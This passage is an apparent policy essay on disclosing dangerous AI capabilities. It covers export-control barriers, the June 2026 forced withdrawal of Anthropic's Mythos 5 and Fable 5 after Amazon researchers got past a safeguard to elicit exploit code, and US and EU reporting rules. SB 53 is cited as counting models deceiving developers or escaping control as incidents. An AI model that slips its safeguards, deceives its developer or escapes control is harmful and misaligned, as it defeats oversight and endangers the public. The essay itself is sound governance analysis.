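Classifying warnings would keep them from many of the people best able to help. Hersman expects only a small group of US citizens to have access, but many DNA suppliers are in other countries. She proposes issuing less secret versions of each warning, so that a supplier could learn which sequences to refuse without learning how an intelligence agency found out about them. That would work for a list of sequences, but a foreign drug company would need to know more about the virus and might not be told.

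### When silence is the safer choice

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, including technical knowledge. Sharing such knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Hersman points out that a company may face civil penalties or criminal charges for passing on weapons-related findings. It avoids that risk by staying silent, even if that leaves everyone else in more danger.

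Suppose the company with the altered-virus finding wants advice from a British virologist in London and a German virologist on its staff in California. Its lawyers may tell it to get a licence before it shows either virologist the model's reasoning. The application could take months, and the company would have to describe the hazard to more people in the process. If it tells nobody, it pays no legal fees, and its earlier discovery could stay secret even if another model produces the same method two years later.

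Other laws also discourage testing and information sharing. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving or passing on its output. A tester who makes an illegal substance to prove that a model's recipe works commits a crime. Companies also worry that sharing information with competitors will look like collusion, although US regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not normally raise antitrust concerns.

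Hersman thinks a formal centre could decide who may receive which information, with legal protection like that in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Congress might also have to change the export rules. Reporting to an American official would avoid the most obvious difficulty with those rules, but the same difficulty would arise if the official then wanted to tell a vaccine maker in Denmark.

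### Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026

The government's use of export controls that summer gave companies another reason for caution. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and security. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the order disclaimed any power to require licences or advance approval for AI models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use them.

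Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order covered only foreigners, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hersman describes this as the government forcing Anthropic to take the models down, which was the order's effect, though not what it specified.

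The two sides gave different reasons for the order. Anthropic stated that evening that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards only verbally. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave as a reason his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts can be true, since naming a feared user does not tell a developer which safeguard failed, but Anthropic's statement left out Lutnick's reason.

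Anthropic also later described the flaw in more detail. On 12 June it mentioned a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that Amazon's researchers had once got the model to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company says every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back on sale.

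The government has given a less detailed account. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, as the *Wall Street Journal* had reported. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said no rule required them to.

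When asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may still have considered the remaining risk too high, though outsiders can't tell without seeing the assessment.

Officials seem to have treated two different warnings as one. The first was Amazon's discovery of a gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards, which ordinary CVD would have suited well. Within 18 days, Anthropic produced a filter that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. The second was Lutnick's fear of foreign military users, which concerned the model's underlying ability, something no single repair could remove.

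The settlement dealt with both. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and his letter noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and agencies were on the list. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a review of the risks the models "now presented" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic promised earlier access for government testers, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

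Even the legal basis was uncertain. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the power covered models people use over the internet without receiving a copy. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

Defenders also lost access to the models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to restore it. OpenAI had to accept a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who protect computer systems (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic both sell these tools, but the objection is still fair.

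An agreed scale of severity might have prevented the worst of the dispute. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a method for evading safeguards by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. But the companies writing the scale also make or sell the models, so a government would be unwise to rely on their scores alone.

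The events of June also gave developers poor incentives for reporting. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If that is true, cooperation did not protect the company. A developer that expects a report to lead to a recall has a reason to report its competitors' flaws and keep quiet about its own. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict models if they don't follow the voluntary process.

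*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) recommended that bureau as the coordinator. Its table of alternatives includes the AI testing institute that has since become CAISI, and notes that companies might report more willingly to a body that isn't a regulator. After June 2026, CAISI looks like the better choice.

### What the law requires developers to report

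By December 2026, reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models were in force in California and the European Union, and New York's were about to take effect.

| Rule | Status | Who receives reports of incidents | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
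| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to developers that sign it | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

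Under SB 53, an incident is roughly harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model can have a dangerous capability before any of these happens. If a model works out during a test how a virus could escape its vaccine, nobody is hurt and no model has escaped, so the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply. Kraprayoon and colleagues want reports of capabilities because such reports can arrive before there is an incident.

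Some existing duties come closer. SB 53 requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. Developers that sign the EU code give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before release. In California, a developer that made a finding the day after sending a summary could wait three months to report it. Both rules send the warning only to a regulator, and neither requires the regulator to find the vaccine makers or DNA suppliers who could act on it.

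The United States briefly required AI developers to report capabilities. Under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, developers had to give the Commerce Department the results of certain safety tests. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His June 2026 order instead invites developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

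That order also asks the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities (Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026)). Anthropic has agreed to join it. But most software flaws have owners, and CERT/CC already coordinates their disclosure. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with industry, but Hersman judged that it too was mostly about computer security and did not call for a centre like hers.

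### Secrecy without a deadline

Warnings sent through a confidential channel with no disclosure deadline could stay secret permanently. The lock trade reportedly kept quiet about a weakness in master-key systems for decades, and an AI company would have similar reasons to stay silent. So would an agency that had ignored a warning or wanted to use a capability itself.

A dangerous method may have to stay secret for years, but that doesn't justify hiding that someone reported a hazard or how defenders responded.

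Both proposals could also hide those things. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests, and they list closed advisory meetings as an advantage of one possible home for the coordinator. Hersman would let companies help run a centre that holds damaging findings about them. These measures should bring in more reports, but they also make neglect harder to detect. Suppose a coordinator takes in 100 reports a year and resolves 70. After five years it has 150 open cases, and outsiders can't tell whether the drugs are taking a long time or nobody is working on them.

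The events of June partly support the objection. The public learned what Lutnick feared because journalists obtained his letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

### What could replace the deadline

A coordinator could set a date for reviewing each secret instead of a date for publishing it. Hersman's plan to lower the secrecy of information over time is a version of this. How long secrets last depends heavily on how often reviewers renew them. If a secret has a 95% chance of being renewed at each six-monthly review, it has a 60% chance of lasting five years. If the chance of renewal is 80%, the chance of lasting five years falls to 11%.

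Reviewers will tend to renew secrecy because nobody blames them for keeping it. The rule could therefore make the existence of the report and the kind of hazard public on the review date unless someone gave written reasons against it, but keep the method secret unless someone showed that releasing it was safe. A review should also come early if another developer's model shows the same ability or a treatment appears, since either would change how useful the secrecy is.

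Independent overseers could check whether anyone acted on the reports. They would need permission to read the reports in full, and neither the developer nor the lead agency should appoint them. Outsiders can confirm a flaw without publishing it, as Dutch government cryptographers did with the Mifare card, but overseers also need the power to demand answers. The House committee got Kessler to admit that other departments had not reviewed the June letter, but it did not get an answer on whether Amazon's chief executive had intervened.

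A public summary would let everyone else judge the system without learning any methods. It could give the number of reports in each field, the typical time before defenders received a warning, and the number of cases still open after a year. SB 53 already requires something similar for incidents, with anonymised annual reports from 2027. The coordinator could also publish a hash of each report, as Anthropic does for software flaws, so that nobody could delete an embarrassing report unnoticed.

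Summaries carry some risk when there are few reports. If the only biological report of the year appears just after a well-known model's launch, readers will guess which model it concerns, and attackers may start experimenting with it. Combining figures from several fields or delaying them by a year would reduce that risk, but a year's delay would also leave readers waiting a long time to learn that an agency has ignored a warning.

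None of these measures gives the finder a threat she can carry out alone, as a disclosure deadline does. A deadline for escalation would give her some of that leverage. If the working group had not answered within 45 days, she could take the report to the overseers, and after 90 days to a committee of Congress whose members are allowed to see secret material. The method would remain private, but an agency could no longer end the matter by ignoring her. She would still depend on the committee to care. A finder outside the United States would need a similar route through her own government.
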